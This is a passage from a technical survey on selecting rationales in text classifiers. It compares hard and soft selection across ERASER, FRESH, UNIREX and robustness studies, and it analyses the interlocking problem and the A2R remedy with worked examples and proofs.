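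$\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}$ is the student's ordinary loss for prediction and length. $S^T_l$ and $S^S_l$ are the teacher's and student's Gumbel-softmax values for token $l$, and $Y^T$ and $Y^S$ are their class probabilities. If the teacher's value for "superb" is 0.9 and the student's is 0.5, that token adds 0.37 to the sum. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.3, so most of the training signal comes from the teacher. The temperature starts high, which keeps the teacher's values away from 0 and 1. As it falls, the values become nearly binary, and the student is trained to match them.

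The test on text used IMDB film reviews cut to 256 tokens, with about 10% of the tokens selected. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Network | Full text | Hard selection | Hard selection with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

With a teacher, the small networks classified reviews more accurately from a tenth of the words than networks of the same size did from the full text. The full-text networks had no teacher, so part of the gain may come from the teacher rather than the rationales.

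Experiments on images suggest that a teacher helps mainly through its selections. On a ten-class task, a small network with hard selection reached 88.9% accuracy alone and 96.8% with a teacher. Copying only the teacher's selections gave 96.7%, while copying only its predictions gave 70.2%, worse than having no teacher. With a teacher of its own size, the network reached 91.1%, so part of the benefit came from having a more direct training signal.

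The student keeps the guarantee of exclusion, and neither the student nor the teacher needs human rationales for training. *Learn from A Rationalist* does not measure agreement with human annotators, on the grounds that a selection that exposes a real bias in the data would score badly. For example, if a biased dataset led a classifier to diagnose cancer from the hospital's name, the name would be an accurate rationale and a useful warning, but no doctor would have marked it.

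## How the two perform in published comparisons

The claim that hard selection performs poorly without gold rationales rests mainly on two comparisons, one from 2019 in the ERASER benchmark and one from 2020 in the paper that introduced FRESH. Both used BERT, a 2018 language model, or closely related models. Later tests have mostly used models of that generation, so the figures below are weak evidence of how either kind of selection would perform with a current large language model.

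### Hard selection with and without gold rationales

DeYoung and colleagues trained two versions of Lei and colleagues' selector and predictor on each of ERASER's seven datasets. They trained one on class labels alone and the other with an extra loss that penalized differences between the selector's choices and the gold rationales. The table also gives the class score of DeYoung and colleagues' soft model, an attention classifier that reads the whole text. Class scores are accuracy for CoS-E and macro F1 for the other datasets.

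| Dataset | Class score, hard with gold | Class score, hard without gold | Class score, soft | Token F1, hard with gold | Token F1, hard without gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.429 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BoolQ | 0.381 | 0.380 | 0.471 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.970 | 0.285 | 0.322 |
| FEVER | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.870 | 0.234 | 0.000 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.456 | 0.000 |
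| CoS-E | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.487 | 0.331 | 0.000 |
| e-SNLI | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.960 | 0.692 | 0.379 |

Withholding the gold rationales hardly changed classification scores, with the largest loss being 1.4 points on e-SNLI. But on FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, token F1 fell to zero, which means the selector picked essentially none of the words that annotators had marked. This failure could not be detected from the classification score alone, which on FEVER only moved from 0.719 to 0.718.

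This is the best evidence for the claim, but the pattern doesn't hold across the whole table. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, which have by far the longest texts, the version with gold rationales also scored zero, so the lack of them cannot explain the failure there. On the film reviews, token F1 was slightly higher without gold rationales, but IOU F1 fell from 0.124 to 0.012. The selector therefore found a few more of the right words, but in scattered pieces. Gold rationales may also have misled the selector on this dataset. According to Jain and colleagues, they cover 9% of the text in the training reviews and 31% in the test reviews, so a selector that imitates the training annotations will mark too little of the test reviews.

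DeYoung and colleagues also trained a pipeline of two BERT models, in which one learned from gold rationales to select evidence and the other classified the text from that evidence. On FEVER it reached a class score of 0.877 and a token F1 of 0.812. On Evidence Inference its class score was 0.708, far above the soft model's 0.429. A predictor given only an excerpt can therefore match or beat one given the full text, at least when the selector is trained on human rationales. On film reviews and e-SNLI, however, the pipeline scored 0.860 and 0.733, below the hard model trained without gold rationales.

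### What the soft model's lead means

In classification, the soft model outscored the hard model trained without gold rationales by 15 points on FEVER, 9 on BoolQ, 6 on e-SNLI and 5 on film reviews. It led by about one point on MultiRC and CoS-E and trailed by 3 points on Evidence Inference.

This lead comes from the full-text classifier that all three kinds of soft score share, so it is not evidence that any of those scores selects good words. Differences in word vectors may also explain some of the lead. DeYoung and colleagues could not run the BERT version of the hard model on the larger datasets, and they replaced BERT with the older GloVe vectors in the soft model on Evidence Inference and BoolQ.

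The soft scores also did poorly on some datasets. On FEVER, attention ranked the gold tokens no better than chance, with an AUPRC of 0.235 against 0.244 for random scores. On CoS-E, the figures were 0.606 and 0.594. Attention did somewhat better than chance on MultiRC (0.244 against 0.186) and e-SNLI (0.395 against 0.357), and much better on Evidence Inference (0.506 against 0.014) and BoolQ (0.525 against 0.074). The last two results are puzzling because gradient scores from the same classifiers were at chance level and the classifiers themselves performed poorly.

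The hard selector's score of 0 on FEVER and attention's 0.235 do not show that attention performed better, because the first is a token F1 and the second is an AUPRC, which cannot fall to zero. In a text of 100 tokens with 20 gold ones, roughly FEVER's average share, an empty selection has a token F1 of 0. A random ranking of the same text has an AUPRC of about 0.2, and even the worst possible ranking, with every gold token at the bottom, gets 0.11. Token F1 can also be too generous, since highlighting the entire text would score 0.33, more than the hard selector achieved on FEVER when trained with gold rationales.

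The ERASER results don't include a fair comparison of the two. Such a comparison would either keep only as many of the top-scoring soft tokens as the hard selector picks and compute token F1 for both, or rank the hard selector's tokens by selection probability and compute AUPRC for both.

### How FRESH works

Jain and colleagues attributed the problem to training the selector and predictor jointly, so they trained them separately. Their method, FRESH, first takes soft scores from the attention or gradients of a model trained on the full texts. It then reduces each text to its top-scoring tokens or best contiguous span, and trains a new classifier on only the shortened texts.

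Jain and colleagues set the rationale length to the average share of the text covered by human rationales, rounded to the nearest 10%, and used 20% where no human rationales existed. In the 14-token example review, 20% comes to three tokens. Under the earlier soft mask, the best contiguous span is "acting is superb", but the three top tokens are "slow", "acting" and "superb". With the top tokens, the new classifier would receive "slow acting superb" with the label "positive", although the reviewer had called only the start slow. Both rules discard context, and picking separate tokens can also create a phrase that isn't in the original text.

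FRESH trains each of its models with ordinary backpropagation, because no gradient has to pass through the hard selection step. It has no penalties on length or fragmentation to balance against accuracy. However, the selector gets no training signal about which words would help the final classifier.

The soft scores don't have to be faithful, because the final classifier reads only the excerpt, however it was chosen. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the method selects a given excerpt or how the classifier uses it.

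Since FRESH is soft only in its scoring, its success cannot support soft selection in which the predictor keeps the whole text.

### FRESH against joint training

Jain and colleagues rebuilt two jointly trained hard models on BERT, the one by Lei and colleagues and HardKuma, the differentiable mask of Bastings and colleagues. They trained each system with five random seeds. The table gives average macro F1 for selections of separate tokens, with the lowest and highest seed in brackets:

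| Dataset (share of text kept) | Full text | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, film sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AGNews, news topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.72 (0.19–0.80) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Evidence Inference, abstracts (10%) | 0.73 | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) |
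| Movie Reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | – | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |

FRESH came within a few points of the full-text classifier on most datasets, although its predictor received only 10 to 30% of the text. It clearly beat Lei and colleagues' model on SST, Evidence Inference and film reviews. The two scored nearly the same on AGNews and MultiRC, though FRESH rose to 0.67 on MultiRC when it used gradient scores and contiguous spans.

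The spread between seeds is as informative as the averages. On SST, the best run of Lei and colleagues' model scored 0.84, above every run of FRESH with attention, and the worst scored 0.47, about chance level. A developer could train the model with several seeds and keep the copy that classifies held-out texts best, which requires class labels but no gold rationales. This takes more computation, in addition to the search for good penalty weights. Jain and colleagues tried 20 settings of the weights and found that with many of them the selector kept either the entire text or nothing.

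Both of the older models tended to collapse in this way, so Jain and colleagues forced their selections to the target length at test time. The predictors had not been trained on selections cut like this, and that mismatch may explain some of FRESH's lead. HardKuma was probably at the greatest disadvantage, because Jain and colleagues did not tune its hyperparameters and fine-tuned only the top two layers of BERT. They warn that replacing word vectors with zeros may harm training in this setup. Guerreiro and Martins, who tuned HardKuma carefully, found that it performed about as well as methods without sampling.

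Jain and colleagues also supplied gold rationales for 20, 50 or 100% of the training texts on two datasets. On Evidence Inference, this helped the model of Lei and colleagues considerably and FRESH slightly. On MultiRC, it improved neither model's classification. In ERASER, gold rationales made no difference to the model of Lei and colleagues on Evidence Inference, but ERASER used full medical articles, while Jain and colleagues used abstracts.

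The results are therefore evidence against training a selector and predictor together through a sampled mask, but not against hard selection in general, since the winning system also uses it.

### People reading the excerpts

Jain and colleagues also put people in the predictor's place. For 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions, three workers each saw only an excerpt and chose the class. These are the shares that the majority got right:

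| Source of the excerpt | Reviews, spans | Reviews, separate words | MultiRC, spans | MultiRC, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 84% | 65% | 65% | 58% |
| Lei and colleagues | 88% | 84% | 57% | 66% |
| FRESH | 92% | 87% | 69% | 65% |

With excerpts that annotators had marked, the workers got 99% of the film reviews and 87% of the MultiRC questions right. They did better with FRESH's spans than with those of Lei and colleagues on both tasks, but the difference on the film reviews was only four reviews. They classified 84% of the reviews correctly from a random span, because a span covering 30% of a long review usually contains an opinion. MultiRC is the harder test because the excerpt has to contain one particular fact. On that task, the workers' accuracy was only 4 points higher with FRESH's spans than with random ones, and it was lower with those of Lei and colleagues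 than with random ones.

The workers also rated the excerpts' readability from 1 to 5. For film reviews, spans scored 4.17 with Lei and colleagues' system and 3.88 with FRESH, while separate words scored 2.90 and 3.63. Readability evidently depended at least as much on whether the excerpts were spans or separate words as on which system selected them.

### Comparisons with one encoder for every method

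Differences between base models complicate the ERASER results. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) removed that problem by building every method on BigBird, a transformer for long inputs. It ran each method with three seeds on five datasets. Among methods that trained without gold rationales, FRESH and A2R scored high on comprehensiveness and sufficiency and low on classification. Soft scores from integrated gradients, which add up a word's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, showed the reverse pattern.

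The size of this trade-off is hard to judge from Chan and colleagues' summary, because they rescaled each measure so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1. Three classifiers with accuracies of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95 would score 0, 0.5 and 1. They also tuned every method on a combined score that included agreement with gold rationales, so these annotations influenced even the methods trained without them.

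Results from the paper's own method suggest that the trade-off isn't fixed. The method gives the classifier the whole text but trains it to become less certain when the high-scoring words are missing and to stay certain when only those words remain. When trained without gold rationales, it had the highest faithfulness score and nearly the highest classification score, and its combined score was 9.2% higher than that of the strongest older method.

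A more recent experiment supplies the ranking comparison that ERASER lacks. In 2025, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* compared hard models with soft scores for an ordinary classifier, using the same BERT-type model within each dataset and computing AUPRC for all of them. Besides integrated gradients and LIME, the soft scores included Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a word to many random subsets of the text. The paper's own single model, which led on both datasets, is left out here:

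| Method | Film reviews, class F1 | Film reviews, AUPRC | Abstracts, class F1 | Abstracts, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selector and predictor | 0.930 | 0.516 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.474 | 0.654 | 0.268 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.376 | 0.776 | 0.315 |
| LIME | 0.965 | 0.379 | 0.776 | 0.272 |
| Shapley values | 0.965 | 0.442 | 0.776 | 0.309 |
| Random scores | – | 0.316 | – | 0.220 |

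On the film reviews, the hard selector agreed with annotators better than any of these soft scores, although its training loss used no gold rationales. This contradicts the claim that hard selection needs gold rationales to pick plausible words. However, the hard selector lost 3.5 points of class F1. On the scientific abstracts, where it could not give each class its own rationale, it did no better than LIME and worse than the other two.

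The hard selector may have succeeded on the reviews because human rationales were used to help choose which version of each model to keep. A developer without these annotations might have kept a collapsed version without noticing. The classification gap on the abstracts is also uncertain, because results on that dataset vary a good deal between training runs.

### Text from another domain

A hard selector might do worse on unfamiliar text, since the predictor sees only the selected words and cannot make up for a poor selection. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, using two groups of three datasets. One group contained sentences from film reviews (SST), longer film reviews (IMDB) and Yelp reviews. The other contained Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They trained models on each dataset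 and tested them on the other two in its group without retraining, giving 12 combinations.

They built HardKuma on an LSTM, a recurrent network, and FRESH on BERT, and compared each with a full-text classifier of the same type. FRESH worked best with scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Some of the macro F1 scores, averaged over five runs, are:

| Trained on → tested on | LSTM, full text | HardKuma | BERT, full text | FRESH, scaled attention |
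|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → SST | 81.7 | 77.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| SST → IMDB | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| SST → Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp → SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Pantry → instruments | 55.9 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 |

HardKuma did not differ significantly from its full-text counterpart in 9 of the 12 combinations, and FRESH did not differ significantly from its own in 5. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that both can work outside their training domain without much loss. That is a generous reading, because a test on five runs can easily miss a real difference, and HardKuma was compared with a weaker full-text model, an LSTM that scores only 41.0 on Yelp.

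The paper also states that FRESH, with its better scoring methods, classified more accurately than HardKuma in all cases, but it did so in only 16 of 18, counting the in-domain tests. One exception is the model trained on Yelp and tested on SST, where FRESH scored 59.3 (67.2 with its next-best scoring method) and HardKuma scored 72.4. FRESH used BERT and HardKuma used an LSTM, so the comparison is weak evidence about their methods of selecting rationales.

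Rationale length may explain the failure on SST. FRESH kept 10% of each Yelp review in training, or about 15 words, and then 20% of each SST sentence, or about three words. HardKuma sets its own rationale length, but the share of words it selects depends on its training data. It selected 57% of the words in SST sentences when trained on SST and 14% when trained on Yelp.

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected the comprehensiveness of soft scores on the full-text BERT classifier to fall on unfamiliar text, but it often rose. For a model trained on Yelp, scores from DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its value for a blank input, had a comprehensiveness of 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. The comprehensiveness of random scores also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's lead over chance stayed at 0.04. The increases occurred because the classifier had become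 more sensitive to the removal of words. Plain attention did worse than random scores in some combinations of datasets, while scaled attention did better than random scores in every combination.

FRESH's performance also depended heavily on the choice of soft score. Trained on SST and tested on IMDB, it scored 81.8 with scaled attention and 52.6 with plain attention. The scores' comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which a developer might use to choose between them, predicted FRESH's accuracy with statistical significance in only 4 of the 18 combinations.

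### Text with misleading additions

Hard selection may help when a text contains irrelevant material, because the selector can leave it out. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted a misleading sentence at the start or end of each test text without changing the correct answer. For example, "The tea looks horrible" might be added to a positive beer review. They compared the sparse-prior model of Paranjape and colleagues and SPECTRA, the deterministic method of Guerreiro and Martins, with an ordinary BERT that reads the whole text. None of the models had seen such sentences in training.

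The table gives accuracy before and after the insertion, except for SQuAD, a task of finding answers in a passage, where it gives F1:

| Task | Full text | Sparse prior | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
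| Hotels, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

The hard models lost less than the full-text model on four of the five tasks, but they did not always end with a higher score. On SQuAD, both started so far behind that they were still behind after the insertion, and on FEVER, SPECTRA ended slightly below the full-text model. The clearest benefit was on the beer reviews, with a lead of almost 30 points.

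The advantage reversed on the hotel reviews, where SPECTRA performed close to chance. Chen and colleagues traced this to the words in the inserted sentences. When they added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the sparse-prior selector picked the adjective 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so half the time. The selector had learned to pick words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. Once it passes such a word to the predictor, the predictor has little other text to offset it.

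Training with gold rationales did not make the selectors more robust to inserted sentences. On MultiRC, it raised the sparse-prior model's agreement with annotators from 15.8 to 36.1 and its accuracy without insertions from 65.4 to 68.7. But the selector also picked 58.7% of the inserted sentences, up from 35.8%, and accuracy after the insertion was almost the same (63.7 with gold rationales, 63.6 without). On FEVER, accuracy after the insertion was slightly lower with gold rationales (81.4 against 82.6).

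A remedy that needs no human annotation worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalized the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, the sparse-prior model's accuracy after the misleading insertion rose from 82.6 to 87.0, even though the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the claims.

### Selecting whole excerpts

Recent work has also applied hard selection to units larger than words. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) usually splits a long document into overlapping 256-token excerpts and scores every excerpt for every class. In the simplest version, the highest-scoring excerpt for a class alone determines that class's final score. To save memory, the program first scores all the excerpts without storing the values needed to compute gradients, then reruns the highest-scoring ones and trains on those.

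An average story in one of Cadigan and colleagues' datasets has 3,370 tokens and yields about 50 excerpts, so the selector chooses among about 50 candidates for each class instead of $2^{3370}$ masks. On stories labelled with trigger warnings, their model reached a macro F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.352 for the best earlier system. The same model, trained only on document labels, classified single passages with an average accuracy of 70.9%.

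On a benchmark of long documents, the method scored 85.3% on newsgroup posts, compared with 84.8% for an ordinary BERT classifier, and the two were level on book summaries. On European legal acts, which have more than 4,000 possible labels, it scored 69.2 to BERT's 73.1. These results do not isolate the effect of selecting excerpts, because Cadigan and colleagues used the large version of RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. For the legal acts, they also had to shorten the excerpts to 64 tokens to fit them in memory. They did not compare their excerpts with soft scores. A reader would also have to search through a 256-token excerpt to find the words that mattered.

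## Why a hard selector and its predictor get stuck

When Jain and colleagues retrained Lei and colleagues' hard model, its scores varied widely with the random seed. Noisy gradients probably account for some of that variation, but *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* identifies a problem, called interlocking, that exact gradients would not remove. The predictor trains only on the text the selector passes to it, so it gets better at classifying from the selector's current choice but stays bad at classifying from any other. A better choice can therefore produce a higher loss than the current one.

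### A game with two sentences

The paper's example is a text of two sentences, from which the selector must pick one. The first sentence is the better evidence for the class. The loss depends on the selector's pick and on which sentence the predictor has learned to read:

| | Predictor has learned the first sentence | Predictor has learned the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the first | 1 | 10 |
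| Selector picks the second | 20 | 2 |

The lowest loss is 1, but the two networks can get stuck at a loss of 2 if the selector picks the second sentence and the predictor has learned to use it. Changing only the selector raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. Neither network can lower the loss alone, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

Now let the selector pick at random, choosing the first sentence with probability $\pi$. A predictor that has learned the first sentence has an expected loss of $\pi + 20(1-\pi) = 20 - 19\pi$. One that has learned the second has an expected loss of $10\pi + 2(1-\pi) = 2 + 8\pi$. The best achievable loss is the smaller of the two:

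| Probability of picking the first sentence | Loss, first sentence learned | Loss, second sentence learned | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

If the selector starts at $\pi = 0$, the loss has to rise to about 7.3 before it can improve, so gradient descent leaves the selector at zero. Starting at $\pi = 0.5$ does not help, because the predictor does better by learning the second sentence, which is the worse one. With that predictor, every increase in $\pi$ raises the loss, so the selector drifts back to the second sentence.

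Gold rationales would keep the selector from getting stuck. Suppose annotators had marked the first sentence and training added a penalty of $10(1-\pi)$ for picking the other one. If the predictor had learned the second sentence, the total loss would be $2 + 8\pi + 10(1-\pi) = 12 - 2\pi$, which falls as $\pi$ rises. Interlocking is therefore a more specific and stronger reason why hard selection might need gold rationales than the general difficulty of training it.

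The height of the barrier depends on how badly the predictor performs on a sentence it has not learned. If the predictor could learn both sentences fully, with losses of 1 and 2, its expected loss would be $2 - \pi$ and there would be no barrier. *Learn from A Rationalist* offers some evidence that more capable networks are less affected. On a ten-class image task, hard selection reduced accuracy, compared with using the full image, by 2.0 points for the largest network, 9.2 for the middle one and 17.1 for the smallest. The order was the same on film reviews, but every drop was below 1.5 points. There may also be other reasons why small networks are worse at selecting.

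### Why the hard objective is concave

A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proves in four steps that the best achievable loss in the game is always concave under hard selection.

1. Fix the predictor's parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be its loss on sentence $i$. The expected loss is $L(\pi,\theta) = \sum_i \pi_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$, which is linear in the selection probabilities. (With many texts, it is an average of such sums and is still linear.)
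2. The best achievable loss is $L^*(\pi) = \min_\theta L(\pi,\theta)$, a minimum over linear functions.
3. Mix two selection policies, $\pi = \beta\pi^{(1)} + (1-\beta)\pi^{(2)}$, and let $\theta^*$ be the best predictor for the mixture. Because the loss is linear, $L^*(\pi) = \beta L(\pi^{(1)},\theta^*) + (1-\beta)L(\pi^{(2)},\theta^*)$.
4. On each policy alone, $\theta^*$ can do no better than the predictor that is best for that policy. Therefore

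$$L^*(\pi) \ge \beta L^*(\pi^{(1)}) + (1-\beta)L^*(\pi^{(2)}).$$

A single predictor that has to handle a mixture of two selections never does better than two predictors that each handle one. The proof holds for any predictor architecture and any method of estimating gradients. It also applies to rationales of several tokens if $\pi$ lists the probability of every whole mask.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training gets stuck. A straight line counts as concave, so the loss of $2-\pi$ satisfies the theorem but has no bad local minimum. Concavity allows a local minimum at each corner, where the selector always makes the same choice, but whether a particular dataset has bad local minima has to be tested empirically.

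### When the soft objective is convex

With soft selection, the predictor receives both sentences, weighted by $\alpha$, and the program computes one loss for the weighted input. The paper's second theorem says that the best achievable soft loss $L_a^*(\alpha)$ is convex, so that it has no separate local minima to get stuck in, under three conditions:

1. For every setting of the predictor, the loss $L_a(\alpha,\theta)$ is $\mu$-strongly convex in the weights, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\mu$.
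2. A predictor that is best for weights $\alpha'$ does not do too badly on other weights $\alpha$:

$$L_a(\alpha,\theta^*(\alpha')) - L_a(\alpha,\theta^*(\alpha)) \le \tfrac{l}{2}\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\alpha(X)-\alpha'(X)\rVert_2\big)^2.$$

3. The curvature is at least as large as the constant in that bound, $\mu \ge l$.

The conditions concern two opposing effects on the loss. For a fixed predictor, averaging two sets of weights lowers the loss by an amount that grows with $\mu$. Using one predictor instead of two specialized predictors raises it by an amount that grows with $l$. The objective is convex if the decrease is at least as large as the increase. A hard objective is linear for a fixed predictor, so averaging gives no such decrease.

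These conditions are demanding, as the two-sentence game shows if its sentences are treated as the extreme settings of a soft weight. A predictor that has learned the first sentence has a loss of 20 on the second, 18 more than the specialist, so $l$ must be at least 18, and $\mu$ must then be at least 18 as well. The predictor that has learned only the second sentence must therefore have a loss of at most 1.5 on an equal blend of the two. Its loss is 2 on the second sentence and 10 on the first, so blending in the unfamiliar sentence would have to improve its prediction.

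The paper defends the first condition by arguing that the strong convexity of common loss functions, such as cross-entropy, can outweigh the non-convexity of the network. It defends the second by noting that a constant predictor satisfies it with $l = 0$, and that less extreme predictors with limited capacity should satisfy it for larger $l$. But a constant predictor's loss does not change with the weights, so its $\mu$ is also zero. A predictor that responds strongly to the weights tends to make the first condition easier to satisfy and the second harder.

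A third theorem drops these conditions and assumes instead that the predictor is powerful enough to reach the lowest possible loss, and that no two words have vectors pointing in the same direction. Such a predictor can recognize a word from its vector even if the weight has shrunk it to a hundredth of its length, so every set of nonzero weights permits the same loss. The soft loss is again convex, but only because it is constant over these weights. It has no poor local minima, but training on the class labels doesn't move the selector toward the better sentence.

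### A soft optimum on the wrong sentence

Even a convex loss can have its minimum in the wrong place. In one case sketched in the paper, the best soft weights favor the second sentence although the first is more informative. According to the paper, the minimum usually lies between the corners because the predictor gets more information when both sentences have some weight. This doesn't explain why the less informative sentence might get more weight, but a small example can.

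Suppose that each sentence gives the predictor one number. The first sentence's number averages 4 in positive reviews and −4 in negative ones, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 2. The second sentence's number averages 0.75 and −0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The predictor can classify 97.7% of reviews correctly from the first sentence alone and 93.3% from the second alone. If the two noises are independent, the best weighted sum gives the first sentence a weight of 0.25 and the second 0.75, and classifies 99.4% correctly. The second sentence gets three times the weight because its numbers are on a smaller scale. Highlighting the sentence with the largest weight would therefore mark the less informative one, while a hard selector at its global minimum would pick the first sentence.

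The paper also argues that sparse attention can still suffer from interlocking, because the predictor never learns to use a sentence whose weight is exactly zero, and training therefore does not push the selector to raise that weight. The paper does not test this claim, and Guerreiro and Martins's consistent results with SPECTRA suggest that the problem is not always severe.

### A2R: one set of weights, two predictors

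The remedy in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, A2R (attention-to-rationale), tries to combine the smoother soft landscape with the correct minimum of the hard one. The selector produces one set of weights. A soft predictor reads the whole text with those weights, and a hard predictor, the only one kept after training, reads just the parts with the largest weights, up to a preset share of the text. With $D$ for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two predictors give the same class probabilities and grows as they disagree, training minimizes

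$$\text{selector and soft predictor: } L_{\text{soft}} + \lambda D, \qquad \text{hard predictor: } L_{\text{hard}} + \lambda D.$$

The selector receives gradients only from the soft predictor. When all the weight is on one sentence, both predictors receive the same text and have the same loss, so the soft and hard curves meet at the corners. With $\lambda = 0$ the selector's loss curve is the soft one, and it rises towards the hard one as $\lambda$ grows. Intuition from the two-sentence case suggests that an intermediate value could remove the barrier and still put the minimum at the right corner, but no theorem guarantees that such a value exists.

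To test A2R, the paper first provoked interlocking on purpose. The first sentence of a beer review is usually about appearance. It contains the gold rationale for aroma in only 0.5% of the test reviews, and for palate in 0.2%. In one experiment, the predictor trained on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 epochs before joint training began. In another, a comma or a full stop at the start of the first sentence matched the class in 70, 75 or 80% of training reviews, which made it a useful cue but a weaker one than the real evidence. The table gives token F1 for A2R and for a plain hard selector of the same architecture:

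| Planted problem | Aroma, plain | Aroma, A2R | Palate, plain | Palate, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs on first sentences | 61.5 | 69.2 | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| 15 epochs | 49.3 | 51.7 | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| 20 epochs | 11.0 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cue matches 70% of labels | 63.4 | 69.0 | 47.3 | 50.1 |
| Cue matches 75% | 52.3 | 60.5 | 0.6 | 47.9 |
| Cue matches 80% | 3.4 | 53.2 | 0.6 | 43.5 |

With the strongest cue on aroma, the plain selector chose the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews, compared with 29.8% for A2R. The plain selector's accuracy was 83.3%, and A2R's was 85.8%. A developer with only class labels would have seen this 2.5-point gap and could easily have missed that the plain selector's rationales were almost all wrong.

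On ordinary data, with nothing planted, the differences were smaller:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hard selector | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 | 24.1 |
| HardKuma | 71.5 | 68.1 | 46.7 | 27.0 |
| A2R | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 34.9 |

A2R gained almost nothing on appearance, which fits the theory. When the plain selector trained on aroma or palate, it chose sentences about the beer's overall quality in more than 20% of reviews for the first seven epochs. The paper found no severe problem of this kind on appearance, so A2R had little to fix. The paper chose which models to keep by their accuracy on held-out reviews, which someone without annotations could also do.

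Later comparisons are less favorable to A2R. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, A2R agreed with annotators slightly less than the plain hard selector did on film reviews. Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, list a published F1 of 57.4 for A2R on the palate reviews. The plain method has a published score of 65.5 there, but it scored only 50.6 when Hu and Yu rebuilt it. Implementation can therefore matter more than the remedy.

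### Other ways out of the trap

In the two-sentence game, the selector switches to the first sentence as soon as the predictor's loss on it drops below its loss on the second. One way to bring that about is to show the predictor more than the selector's current choice. Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, published in 2025, begin by splitting the hard selector's loss for a rationale $Z$ and class $Y$ into two parts:

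$$H_c(Y,\hat Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat Y \mid Z)\big).$$

The first term is how uncertain an ideal reader of the rationale would still be about the class. The second is how much worse the actual predictor does than that reader. A good rationale guarantees only that the first term is low. If the specialists in the game are ideal readers, then 1 of the loss of 10 on the first sentence comes from the sentence itself, and 9 comes from the predictor's unfamiliarity with it.

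The narrowing also appeared in training on reviews of beer appearance. After about 100 epochs, the selector changed only about two tokens per text from one training step to the next. Accuracy on the training reviews kept rising, but neither the rationales nor accuracy on held-out reviews improved. On some hotel reviews, the predictor was less accurate with human rationales than with the selector's choices.

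Training the predictor on entirely random masks, to expose it equally to every selection, failed completely. About 82% of the tokens in those beer reviews lie outside the gold rationale, so the predictor received mostly noise. Liu and colleagues therefore stay close to the selector's choice. During training, they drop each selected token with a probability of 0.3 and replace the dropped tokens with an equal number of unselected ones. F1 rose on all six datasets they tested, for instance from 51.2 to 59.9 on palate and from 46.8 to 48.0 on hotel service.

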